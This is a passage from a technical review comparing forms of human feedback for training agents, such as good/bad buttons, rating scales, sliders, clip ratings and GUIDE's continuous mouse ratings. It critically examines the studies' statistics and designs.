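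*How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) estimated how much information film ratings convey in practice. It used data from people who had rated the same films twice to calculate how much the first rating revealed about the second. If both ratings express the same opinion and their errors are independent, this figure is a lower limit on what one rating reveals about the opinion. It was 0.42 bits for a two-level scale, 0.83 for six levels and 0.81 for ten. The ten-level scale thus conveyed nearly twice as much as the two-level scale, but no more than the six-level one. Ten-level ratings took longer than two-level ratings but still conveyed more per second, at 0.19 bits compared with 0.11.

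### Rating the same clips twice

Forty-five workers used the button and 45 used the scale, and each worker judged 200 clips. The second 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order, but the workers were not told. Three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand did not notice the repetition. The robot was half trained, and three of its six attempts succeeded.

Yu and colleagues left negative numbers off the scale because a zero in the middle would have encouraged people to sort the moves into good and bad, which would have given the scale an unfair advantage.

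Workers with the button gave the same judgement both times for 76.3% of the clips. Workers with the scale chose exactly the same number for only 25.2%, though their two ratings were within one point of each other for 58.2% and within two points for 77.7%. The button was significantly more consistent than the scale when the scale ratings had to match exactly or within one point (p < 0.0001), but not when they could differ by up to two points (p = 0.775). Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference disappears if small mismatches are allowed.

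A tolerance of two points is generous. A first rating of 5 then matches anything from 3 to 7, which is five of the eleven levels and may include both mild criticism and mild praise. The study doesn't report how often ratings would match by chance, but this can be calculated. If everyone chose at random, with every option equally likely, two button presses would match half the time. On the 0-10 scale, 11 of the 121 possible pairs of ratings match exactly, 31 differ by at most one point, and 49 differ by at most two.

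| Feedback | Observed agreement | Agreement by chance | Share of the gap between chance and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| Scale, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 18% |
| Scale, within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 44% |
| Scale, within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 63% |

After this correction, the scale looks less consistent than the button with a tolerance of one point but more consistent with a tolerance of two, and there is no strong reason to choose one tolerance over the other.

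The correction also depends heavily on the assumption that people use all the levels equally. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated longer stretches of behaviour. Their ratings were far from evenly spread, and they did not all use the same number of levels. If a worker in the button study had chosen at random from only the numbers 5 to 9, 76% of the pairs would have been within two points, and the observed 77.7% would be hardly better than guessing. Chance agreement also rises when a worker clicks "good" most of the time, reaching 68% for a worker who does so 80% of the time. A fair correction would use each worker's own distribution of ratings.

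The correlation between a person's two sets of ratings would measure consistency without a tolerance for how far apart matching ratings can be, but Yu and colleagues do not report it. Survey research on consistency across scales is more favorable to fine scales than the exact-match figure is. Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, cite a review of 108 publications in which reliability generally increased with the number of levels, and a later study in which people were most consistent with five to ten levels.

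The button was not very reliable either. Successive clicks on the same clip matched 76.3% of the time. If workers clicked "good" and "bad" equally often, one click gave only about 0.21 bits of information about the next.

### Changes over time and differences between people

The two halves of the study were identical, so any change in a worker's average rating came from the worker. Yu and colleagues counted a change only if it was more than 0.5 points on the 0-10 scale, or more than five percentage points in the share of "good" clicks.

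| Change in the second half | Button | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| More favourable | 23 | 25 |
| Less favourable | 10 | 16 |
| Little change | 12 | 4 |

More than half of the workers became more generous, perhaps because they expected the robot to do well at such a simple task. The change between the first 100 judgements and the second 100 was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 workers with the button and 27 of the 45 with the scale.

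A scale doesn't necessarily make people's opinions less stable, but it does reveal changes that a good/bad button hides. Someone who becomes slightly harder to please may lower an 8 to a 7 but would still click "good". A program that uses the numbers as rewards, such as TAMER, would treat a drop from a run of 8s to a run of 7s as a sign that the moves had become worse, even if only the person's standards had changed.

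Workers also differed from each other in how often they used each feedback level. After correction for the large number of tests, the average worker differed significantly from 58% of the others in the button group and 84% in the scale group. The tests did not compare judgements of particular clips, so two people who ranked every move in the same order would still count as different if one used the numbers from 4 to 8 and the other used 6 to 10. An agent that learns from several trainers would have to adjust for such habits before combining their ratings.

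### Usefulness and cost

Consistent feedback helps only if it tells the agent something useful. Yu and colleagues therefore calculated how closely each worker's judgements followed three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate:

- the advantage, as in COACH;
- the action value divided by the sum of the values of all the actions in that state, which they used for TAMER;
- the rank of the action among the five available, as in policy shaping.

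The button and the scale did not differ significantly on any of them (p = 0.81, 0.97 and 0.75). This does not show that the two forms are equally informative, because a typical test with 45 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and will often miss a smaller one. To establish equality, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. The same applies to the consistency result at two points.

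The scale's lack of a clear advantage is still slightly surprising. Yu and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers. A perfectly accurate trainer with two buttons cannot exceed a correlation of about 0.87 with a quantity that has many different values, because all the "good" moves are tied. A trainer with eleven levels could come closer to 1. The extra levels evidently did not improve the workers' feedback much, which fits with how rarely they repeated an exact number.

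The scale took little extra time. Workers with the button spent an average of 29 minutes 22 seconds on the study, and those with the scale spent 29 minutes 56 seconds, a difference of about 0.17 seconds per clip. Both averages include time spent reading the instructions and taking any breaks. Yu and colleagues infer from these times that the scale required little extra effort, but they did not ask workers how demanding the task was.

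Sparling and Sen measured time and mental effort in an online survey with 348 participants, who rated films and product reviews. Thumbs up or down took 9.92 seconds per item and five stars took 10.05, not a significant difference. A 100-point slider took 11.00 seconds, significantly longer than either. To estimate mental effort, they timed how quickly people clicked a separate button when it turned red, and found no significant differences between the three scales. A modest number of levels therefore seems to require little extra time or effort, at least when people can rate at their own pace.

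### How STEADY filters the ratings

STEADY assumes that a trainer's ratings come from two overlapping distributions, one for moves the trainer likes and one for moves the trainer dislikes. It estimates both distributions during training and compares each new rating with them.

To start the groups, STEADY puts each of the first 20 ratings in the positive group if it is above the average and in the negative group otherwise.

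To label a new rating as positive or negative, the program tries it in each group and keeps the arrangement that leaves the two groups further apart. It measures this separation by the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one group into the other. If no positive rating is lower than any negative one, this distance is the difference between the group averages.

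Suppose the positive group contains 7, 8 and 9, the negative group contains 2, 3 and 4, and the trainer now gives a 7. Adding it to the positive group makes the averages 7.75 and 3, a distance of 4.75. Adding it to the negative group makes them 8 and 4, a distance of 4, so STEADY labels the 7 positive. A more generous trainer might have a positive group of 8, 9 and 10 and a negative group of 5, 6 and 7. The distances would then be 2.5 and 2.75, and STEADY would label the same 7 negative.

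**Weighting the label.** STEADY then calculates a confidence c. Let B be the share of the rating's own group that lies between the two groups' averages, and D the share that lies between its own group's average and the rating itself. Then

c = 1 + B + D if the rating is on the far side of its group's average from the other group

c = 1 − B + D if it is on the near side

TAMER receives c multiplied by +1 or −1 instead of the original rating. If the positive ratings are spread evenly from 6 to 10 and the negative average is 3, B is 0.5. A 10 then counts as 2, a 9 as 1.75 and a 7 as 0.75. But a 6 counts as 1, more than a 7, although it is closer to the negative group. This may be a misprint in the published formula, which is meant to give less weight to positive ratings on the side nearer the negative group.

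If the new rating lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY moves the lowest positive rating to the negative group and the highest negative rating to the positive group, unless the new rating is itself one of these extremes. Yu and colleagues intend this step to correct outliers and reduce the overlap between the groups.

STEADY compares each rating with the trainer's other ratings, so it can adapt to generous and strict trainers. But it always divides the ratings into two groups. If a robot did well and earned only 8s and 9s in its first 20 moves, STEADY would begin by treating the 8s as criticism. This problem was unlikely to arise in the button study because its clips contained many good and bad moves.

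### Where the improvement came from

Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. They processed the scale ratings in four ways, so they had 225 agents in total, including those trained on button feedback. They scored each attempt by adding up the task's handwritten rewards, and the total could range from −50 to 14.

| Feedback given to TAMER | STEADY's lead in average return |
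|---|---|
| Good/bad button | 4.22 |
| Scale ratings minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scale ratings turned into good/bad, with "good" above 5 | 4.99 |
| Scale ratings turned into good/bad, with "good" above the average of the last 20 | 6.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). A lead of 4.22 is substantial. An agent would gain about that much by replacing four moves away from the button with four moves towards it, or by pressing the button in four more attempts out of ten.

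TAMER benefited from the scale's additional levels only after STEADY had reinterpreted them. Without STEADY, the average return was 0.90 lower with the scale than with the button. The unfiltered ratings also did 0.13 worse than the same ratings reduced to good or bad at the midpoint, so keeping the strength of each rating made almost no difference.

It is harder to say which part of STEADY helped. Adjusting the cutoff between good and bad to the trainer's habits cannot fully explain the improvement, because the method that used the average of the last 20 ratings did this too and had the lowest return. The confidence weights may have mattered more, but Yu and colleagues did not test STEADY's labels without them.

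They also compared filtered scale ratings with unfiltered button presses. STEADY can do little with button presses, since every "good" is identical, but other filters might be able to improve them. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) adds a noise detector to Deep COACH, starting with a small set of error-free feedback, and reports successful learning with up to 40% noise. A version based on Deep TAMER learned well with 30% noise and much less well with 40%. The researchers have not yet tested the method with human trainers. Until someone compares the two forms of feedback with a good filter for each, the 4.22 points are evidence for a scale combined with STEADY, not for scales in general.

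The test also favoured STEADY because it used the same data that had inspired the filter, and those data came from one simple task with recorded behaviour. Metz and colleagues suggest that simple feedback suits tasks with a clearly defined outcome, while richer feedback is more useful for open-ended ones. The task here, pressing a button, has a very clear outcome, so a scale might have more to offer in more open-ended tasks.

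### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have repeated the button study directly, but several later experiments bear on its conclusions. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers compared two things people could judge with a number. They showed online participants a robot making tea. One group of 18 rated its performance from 0 to 100, and another 18 estimated what percentage of the task was complete.

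In the four recordings that contained mistakes, performance ratings had average standard deviations of 20 to 28 points across people, compared with about 16 or 17 for progress estimates. The difference was significant in two of the four. When the robot dropped the cup at the beginning and then carried on, people gave its last step an average of 91 for performance but 23 for progress. Some of the disagreement over a scale may therefore come from a vague question rather than the number of levels. In a separate comparison with simpler tasks, progress estimates took no longer than ratings, and workload did not differ significantly on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task is. The study had no good/bad group, so we can't tell from it whether a button would have been more consistent.

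Research on comparisons between two behaviours supports the idea that finer feedback needs a suitable algorithm. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one robot trajectory to another. The robot learned significantly better from these answers, using a model of their noise, than from simple choices between two trajectories. People found choosing slightly easier than using the slider and, to the researchers' surprise, did not find the slider more expressive.

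Finer labels have also helped in work on language models. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) compared binary, three-level and five-level labels for pairs of responses and found that finer labels produced more accurate reward models, which predict human feedback. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that methods designed for binary labels largely waste the additional information in finer ones. Its method learns the boundaries between levels from the data, much as STEADY estimates where a trainer's praise begins.

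Feedback with more levels can also work less well when the signal is unreliable. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) trained programs to infer the quality of a robot's moves from recordings of people's brain activity. Two-level estimates gave the best results when the researchers combined data from people watching the robot and people steering it, but continuous estimates could do better with data from watching alone. Three-level estimates generally did worst, probably because the program misclassified them more often. When the researchers added errors to the two-level estimates, their advantage over three-level estimates disappeared in both the watching-only and combined data.

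## Rating-based learning: how many levels, and how much behaviour per judgement

In TAMER and COACH, trainers judged single actions while the agent kept moving. When trainers rate recorded clips instead, their reaction delay no longer matters and one judgement can cover dozens of actions, but the program has to infer which moments in the clip led to the score.

The usual solution is a reward model that predicts a reward for each step and adds them up over the clip. Suppose a trainer rates a clip of the robot arm moving right and then forward as "good", and a clip of it moving left and then forward as "bad". If the model gives the forward move the same reward in both clips, it can fit both ratings only by giving the move right a higher reward than the move left. It needs both clips to learn this. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on the predicted rewards.

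### Turning rating classes into rewards

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked trainers to put each clip in one of several classes, such as "bad", "okay" and "good". Their program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip, discounting later ones, and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then has to decide which totals this trainer would call "good".

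The program sets the boundaries between ratings by counting how many clips the trainer gave each rating. If the trainer has called three clips bad, four okay and three good, the program sorts the ten predicted totals from lowest to highest and puts one boundary halfway between the third and fourth, and another halfway between the seventh and eighth. The boundaries therefore adapt to strict and generous trainers.

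The program estimates that the trainer will put a clip with total R in class i with a probability proportional to

exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

Here Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class, and k reflects how consistent the designer expects the trainer to be. The product of the two brackets is negative only for the class whose boundaries R lies between, so that class gets the highest probability. With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7 and k set to 20, a clip with a total of 0.4 has a 20% chance of being rated "bad", a 79% chance of "okay" and a 1% chance of "good".

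The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave the trainer's actual answer. If the trainer says "okay", the loss is about 0.2 and the model barely changes. If the trainer says "good", the loss is about 4.4, and the program raises the predicted rewards for the steps in that clip.

### How many classes to offer

White and colleagues first tested the method with computer-generated ratings. More classes improved learning for one simulated robot, Walker, and made it worse for another, Quadruped. They suspect the decline came from the evenly spaced boundaries they had used to generate the ratings.

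One of the researchers then trained Cheetah, a simulated running robot, three times with each number of classes from two to eight. It learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to give each class a clear meaning when there are many. Three runs per setting by a single expert cannot identify the best number, but the result is consistent with the film-rating data, in which ten levels conveyed no more information than six.

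Twenty people who did not know the robots also took part. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. The clips lasted one or two seconds. The rating scale had only two classes, so this study compares rating with choosing but does not test finer scales.

For the two robots with a measurable score, agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on choices, or better. Ratings had a more consistent lead among the three most successful trainers for each robot, but the researchers picked these trainers after seeing the results. In questionnaires, participants described rating as less demanding and less frustrating, and felt more successful at it, but they liked the two methods equally.

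People gave about 14 ratings a minute but made only 8.7 choices, and White and colleagues conclude that rating is more efficient. However, each choice involves two clips, so people who were choosing covered more behaviour, at about 17 clips a minute.

### R4: learning from the order of the classes

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, from January 2026, introduces R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), which needs no boundaries. The paper criticises the earlier loss for pulling every clip in a class towards the middle of that class's range, although some "okay" clips are better than others.

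This is only partly right. In the example with three classes, the probability of "okay" peaks in the middle, at a total of 0.5. But the probability of "good" keeps rising until the total reaches 1, and the probability of "bad" keeps rising as the total falls to 0. The broader objection still holds, because the loss is lowest at one particular total for each class.

R4 uses only the order of the classes:

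1. It picks one clip at random from each class.
2. It adds up the predicted rewards in each clip.
3. It ranks the totals, starting from 0 for the lowest.
4. It calculates the average squared difference between the ranks and the trainer's ratings.

Suppose the trainer rated three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67, and it would be 0 if the model had the order right. Ordinary ranks change only in whole numbers, so the program cannot use them to calculate how a small change in the rewards would reduce the loss. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly with the clips' total rewards.

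The paper proves that, if the ratings contain no errors and the ranks are exact, a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it orders every clip correctly relative to clips from other classes. Errors did less damage to R4 than to the earlier method. In one simulated task, R4 performed about as well with 80% of the ratings moved to a neighbouring class as the earlier method did with 10% moved.

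In another simulation, changing the number of classes made little difference to R4 but strongly affected the earlier method. The best number of levels to offer therefore depends partly on the loss function, and a poor result with many levels does not necessarily mean that people cannot use them.

#### The study with eight participants

The researchers tested R4 with eight people. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that has to move to a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Participants chose their own number of classes and could add a lower one if they saw an even worse clip. They used 4 to 12 classes, with an average of about 6.

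The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings from each person. Hopper's average return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the earlier method. Reacher's was −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with the earlier method (closer to zero is better). Both differences were statistically significant.

Participants reported a low workload on the NASA-TLX, which in this study used a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Average score |
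|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 |
| Effort | 2.29 |
| Feeling hurried | 1.71 |
| Physical demand | 1.57 |
| Feeling insecure | 1.29 |
| Success (higher is better) | 4.86 |
| Overall workload | 2.05 |

The researchers added the questionnaire partway through, so only the last five of the eight participants completed it. Six of the eight gave artificial intelligence, machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field, and they may have found the task easier than other people would. Nobody in the study compared pairs of clips, so these scores do not show that rating is less work than choosing. The survey by White and colleagues is better evidence for that claim.

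### How long a clip should be

The Hopper clips lasted up to 200 steps. The R4 researchers considered 50 steps too short to judge the robot's behaviour, but expected much longer clips to be harder to learn from.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues faced the same choice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early study of feedback on clips. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. With 700 of these answers, simulated robots learned most tasks almost as well as they did from the true reward.

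The researchers then used computer-generated choices between single steps instead of clips, and performance changed greatly. They concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were generally more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

Clip length also affected how long people took to answer. With very short clips, they spent a while working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, answering time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in this proportional range, so that trainers spent little of their time getting oriented.

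Later work supports using clips of medium length. In simulations, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that choices between longer clips seem to give information that is harder to use but covers more of the agent's behaviour. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *SP3O*, and in a small experiment both very short and very long clips could lead to worse results.

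Short clips have the disadvantage that the viewer has to guess what comes next. In the model that Assmus and colleagues use, people judge a clip by its rewards plus an estimate of how well the agent will do afterwards. For a clip of L steps, this estimate has a weight of γ^(L−1). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.91 for a clip of 10 steps and 0.14 for one of 200, so a wrong guess distorts the judgement of the shorter clip much more.

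### One score for a whole episode

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, went further and asked for one score from 0 to 10 for an entire episode, usually 300 steps long. Their program uses the scores to infer which of two episodes the trainer prefers, much as Pref-GUIDE later did with live ratings, rather than predicting the scores themselves.

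Earlier results support this decision. Christiano and colleagues compared learning from choices with learning from exact, computer-generated scores. Choices worked much better for simulated robots, probably because the scores varied widely in size, but neither was consistently better in Atari games.

Converting scores into comparisons also yields more data per judgement, because the program can pair each new score with every earlier one. For example, 300 scores give 44,850 pairs. But the pairs are not independent, and a single mistaken score affects 299 of them.

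To limit the damage, the program is less confident about pairs with similar scores. If two scores differ by d points, it sets the probability that the trainer prefers the higher-scoring episode to

1 − 1 / (2(d + 2)²)

This is 0.99 for scores of 8 and 3, and 0.92 for scores of 8 and 7.5. The correction is mild, since a half-point difference still gives over 90% confidence.

The researchers compared episode scoring with PEBBLE, which learns from choices between pairs of 50-step clips. A simulated teacher supplied the feedback. Episode scoring did as well as PEBBLE or better in all four tasks, although PEBBLE received more than three times as many judgements.

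A human trainer would have answered fewer questions but would not have saved much viewing time, because three choices between pairs of 50-step clips cover 300 steps, the same as one episode.

Liu and colleagues also ran a small test with people, who trained a simulated robot arm to press a button with about 300 scores each. The paper gives the number of users as two in one place and four in another. The interface showed users four earlier episodes with their scores to help them stay consistent, and let them revise old scores or skip an episode. The scores were enough to learn a good policy, but no comparison group trained the arm by another method.

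### Comparing two trajectories with a slider

A trainer who chooses between two clips cannot indicate how much better one is than the other. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* used a slider that let people indicate the size of the difference.

The robot in that study had to serve a drink in the way each person preferred. The program described each trajectory by features such as the drink, speed and path height. It assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of these features and had to learn the weights. Choosing the first trajectory shows only that it has the higher sum, whereas a slider position also shows roughly how large the difference is. The program also estimated how readily each person pushed the slider to the end.

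The researchers first tested this with simulated users in a driving task. The table shows how closely the learned weights matched the true ones after 20 answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| How the program picked the pairs | Choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| To avoid the costliest mistakes | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| To gain the most information | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The slider helped in every case, but so did picking informative pairs. A program that picked informative pairs and used plain choices did about as well as one that used a slider on random pairs.

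Two studies, with 18 and 14 people, compared a 21-position slider with a choice that included an "about equal" option. Each person answered ten questions per method. Models trained on slider answers predicted the same person's later answers significantly better. But those later answers also came from the slider, which may have favoured models that had already learned how the person used it.

Participants also watched the trajectory each method had found for them, and did not rate those from the slider significantly higher than those from plain choice. The slider gave the program a better model of people's answers, but the studies do not show that people preferred the resulting robot behaviour.

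### Judging parts of a written answer

The question of how much one judgement should cover also arises with language models. The model produces an answer word by word, and a single judgement of a long answer does not show which sentence was wrong.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used a different unit of text for each kind of error. People marked irrelevant or repetitive text and factual errors. The program recorded irrelevance and repetition for each part of a sentence, and factual errors for each sentence. People judged missing information for the whole answer. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error.

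Marking errors took workers about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers. But it took much longer per answer, because they marked errors in only one answer per question, whereas for the comparisons they read four answers and judged all six pairs.

The detailed feedback was easier to learn from. Workers agreed with each other more often about specific errors than about which answer was better, although they rarely marked exactly the same words. A reward model trained on overall comparisons predicted people's choices 57.2% of the time, hardly better than chance. The model that compared answers only for missing information was right 70.9% of the time.

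The language model trained on detailed feedback made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the one trained on overall comparisons, but the difference in overall quality was less clear. On 200 test questions, people preferred the detailed-feedback model's answer 61 times and the other model's 49 times, with 90 ties, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

A more recent experiment with a stronger language model also found that detailed feedback takes little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two long answers and mark the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the comparison alone, because people had to read both answers carefully either way.

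People showed negligible agreement on which exact passages to mark, but moderate agreement on which answer was better. CH-Wang and colleagues do not regard the low agreement on passages as a serious problem, because nobody had to mark every fault and people might have endorsed each other's marks if asked.

A language model rewrote the disliked passages and was then trained to prefer the new versions. In human evaluations, it scored 169 Elo points higher than a model trained on ordinary comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. However, only the first model learned from rewritten answers, so some of the improvement may come from the rewriting rather than the finer feedback.

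Even a little extra effort per answer can be too much for large training sets, and many researchers now generate detailed labels automatically. *Text2Grad* (2025), for example, used the language model GPT-4o to mark good and poor phrases. For mathematical reasoning, a program can estimate whether a step is sound by continuing from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that such labels are often noisy and depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, automatic labels for single steps can still be worse than labels from people or language-model judges, although filtering by consensus makes them more reliable.

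## GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE: judging an agent continuously with the mouse

People who rate recorded clips have time to think, but they have to stop and answer a question for every rating. GUIDE, a method from Duke University and the US Army Research Laboratory, instead collects feedback during live training, without questions. The trainer watches the agent and keeps the mouse pointer over a scale from −1 to 1, and the program records the pointer's position at every step. Ji and Chen count ten ratings in five seconds, or about 1,200 in ten minutes of training. Deep TAMER trainers in Bowling gave a signal about every 1.25 seconds, a rate that would produce about 480 in ten minutes.

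The program records the same rating repeatedly while the pointer is still, so the 1,200 ratings contain far fewer separate judgements. The ratings also have no gaps to show when the trainer stopped judging. If the trainer looks away for five seconds and leaves the pointer on the scale, the program records ten more ratings.

### Turning the pointer's position into a reward

*GUIDE* used three games, which the agent saw as images. In Bowling, the reward was the number of pins each roll knocked down. In Find Treasure, the agent had up to 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze that came into view only as it explored. It lost 1 point for each step and gained 10 for reaching the treasure. Hide-and-Seek had the same rewards and time limit, but the agent had to catch another player, which followed a fixed program and moved away when the agent came close.

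GUIDE adds the trainer's rating to the game's own reward:

rₜ = eₜ + fₜ₊ₖ

Here eₜ is the game's reward for step t, and fₜ₊ₖ is the trainer's rating k steps later. The delay gives the trainer time to react. The researchers set it to two seconds for Bowling and one second, or about two steps, for the other games. Suppose the agent turns towards the treasure, and one second later the pointer is at 0.6. If the game's reward for that step is −1, the total reward for the turn is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4.

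Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns from these sums. It suits actions that are numbers, such as the coordinates of the next place to go. The discount factor is 0.99, so a treasure 30 steps away, about the length of an attempt, keeps 74% of its value.

Knox and Stone's experiments suggest that looking so far ahead is risky, because an agent can collect praise by going in circles. An agent cannot gain this way in Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, because each step carries a 1-point penalty and the trainer's feedback can add at most 1 point. Even constant praise only cancels the penalty, so no step before the goal earns more than 0. The researchers do not present the time penalty as a safeguard, but their method would lack this protection in a game without one.

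### A delay the researchers measured on themselves

A key press in TAMER doesn't show which moment it refers to, so TAMER spreads the feedback over a range of earlier actions. *GUIDE* argues that a mouse pointer follows the trainer's opinion closely enough that the whole record can be shifted by a fixed amount of time. It considers this simpler because earlier studies assumed very different ranges of delay.

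The researchers chose the time shifts by trying the games themselves and finding which shifts best matched their ratings to the actions they meant to rate. Participants in the main study did not know the games or the algorithm, so they may have reacted more slowly. Speed seems to have mattered in Hide-and-Seek, where participants who reacted faster in a separate test trained better agents. The researchers think these participants' ratings matched the right actions more closely.

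### When the trainer leaves

During the session, a neural network learns to predict the ratings from what the agent sees and does. After ten minutes the trainer stops rating, and the network's predictions replace the ratings. TAMER fits a similar model but uses it to pick actions directly, whereas GUIDE uses the predictions as part of the reward. The researchers left one attempt in five out of the network's training data to check that it was not just memorising the ratings.

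GUIDE shows a few of the imitation model's predictions for new attempts and describes them as effective substitutes for human feedback. It does not report a comparison with agents that continued with only the game's reward after the human ratings ended at ten minutes, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from the imitation.

The method also assumes that a trainer always gives the same rating to the same action in the same situation. Ji and Chen base their work on evidence that trainers' ratings are inconsistent.

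### Fifty trainers and three games

The researchers recruited 50 adults, paid them $20 each, and told them only to assess the agent's performance. Each person first took six short tests, in which they had to line up a ball with a target, react to a change of colour, predict where a moving ball would go, rotate shapes mentally, fit shapes together, and recognise a maze from a video. *GUIDE* reports ten minutes of feedback for every game, although Ji and Chen, who reused the data, report five for Bowling.

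In Bowling, agents trained with GUIDE did only slightly better than agents that learned with DDPG and no human trainer. In the two harder games, their success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher, and they reached the level of the agents without a trainer in half the time. Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), a news article, describes the 30% as a lead over other human-guided methods, but in the GUIDE paper it is the lead over the same algorithm without a human trainer.

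Trainers may have helped partly by getting the agents to explore. After two minutes of feedback, agents with GUIDE uncovered the Find Treasure maze faster than agents without it, but the difference disappeared later in training. This comparison used only the 15 trainers with the highest test scores.

Those 15 people also trained better agents than the group as a whole. The researchers report a correlation of 7.522 (p = 0.001) between test ranking and agent performance, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. A misplaced decimal point would not fully explain the error, because with 50 people a correlation of 0.7522 would have a p-value far below 0.001, and a p-value of exactly 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45.

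Skill at rotating and fitting shapes is probably linked to training better agents. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) also had 50 people train agents, this time with buttons, in *CREW*, which describes the software behind the GUIDE study. People who did better at rotating and fitting shapes again tended to train better agents. Neither paper makes clear whether these were the same 50 people as in the GUIDE study, so the second result may not be independent of the first. Zhang, Ji and Chen draw no general conclusion from the second result.

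### Did the continuous signal make the difference?

A 30-point lead over an agent with no trainer shows that feedback helped, but not that it had to be continuous. To test that, *GUIDE* compares its method with c-Deep TAMER, in which the trainer presses a button to give positive or negative feedback. The "c" refers to continuous actions. Deep TAMER can compare the predicted feedback for every possible action, but an agent that picks coordinates has too many to compare, so c-Deep TAMER trains a second network to propose the action with the highest predicted feedback.

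GUIDE's success rate was up to 50 percentage points higher than c-Deep TAMER's in the harder games, and more trainers got their agents to any given level of performance with GUIDE. But the input device may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods also differed in many other ways.

| | GUIDE | c-Deep TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pointer position at every step | A press when the trainer chooses |
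| What feedback stands for | Part of the reward for one step | The full value of the action |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0 |
| The game's own reward | Added to the feedback | Not used |
| Delay, Bowling | 2 s | 0.2 to 4 s |
| Delay, other games | 1 s | 0.2 to 1 s |

The game's reward may explain much of the gap. GUIDE's agents received 10 points whenever they reached the treasure, even if the trainer was not paying attention. The button-trained agents had to learn from presses alone that the treasure was worth reaching.

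The results of Zhang and colleagues' CREW study fit this explanation. Agents trained with buttons by the 15 people with the highest test scores beat agents without a trainer by an average of 10 points in Bowling, where the effect of each roll is visible within seconds. In Hide-and-Seek, which requires more planning, they did no better than agents without a trainer. A method that ignores future rewards should produce this pattern with any input device, but the study can't rule out that buttons are too crude for a fast chase.

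The assumed delays may also have favoured GUIDE. In the harder games, the assumed delay for button presses was at most one second, the same delay that the researchers had found best for the pointer. If participants often took longer than that to press a button, c-Deep TAMER would have credited many presses to later actions.

A fair test would use GUIDE's learning algorithm for both groups and change only the input. In a simpler version, the program would round the pointer's position to −1, 0 or 1 before adding it to the reward, making the ratings coarser but no less frequent. If the agents learned just as well, the benefit of hovering would have to come from the steady stream of ratings rather than their fine gradations.

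No study from 2026 appears to have made either comparison. The experiment in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from October 2026, keeps the feedback binary and varies who initiates it. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* tested a slider against plain choices, but people were comparing finished robot movements rather than rating a live agent.

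Rounding would also miss any effect of the device on the trainer. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (2023), a robot learned faster from preference-based feedback than in the other condition, although users rated the two experiences about the same. A follow-up study traced the difference to how well people had taught. People with buttons might likewise pay attention to different things than people with a pointer, and only an experiment with both devices would show whether they do.

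#### Nobody measured the effort

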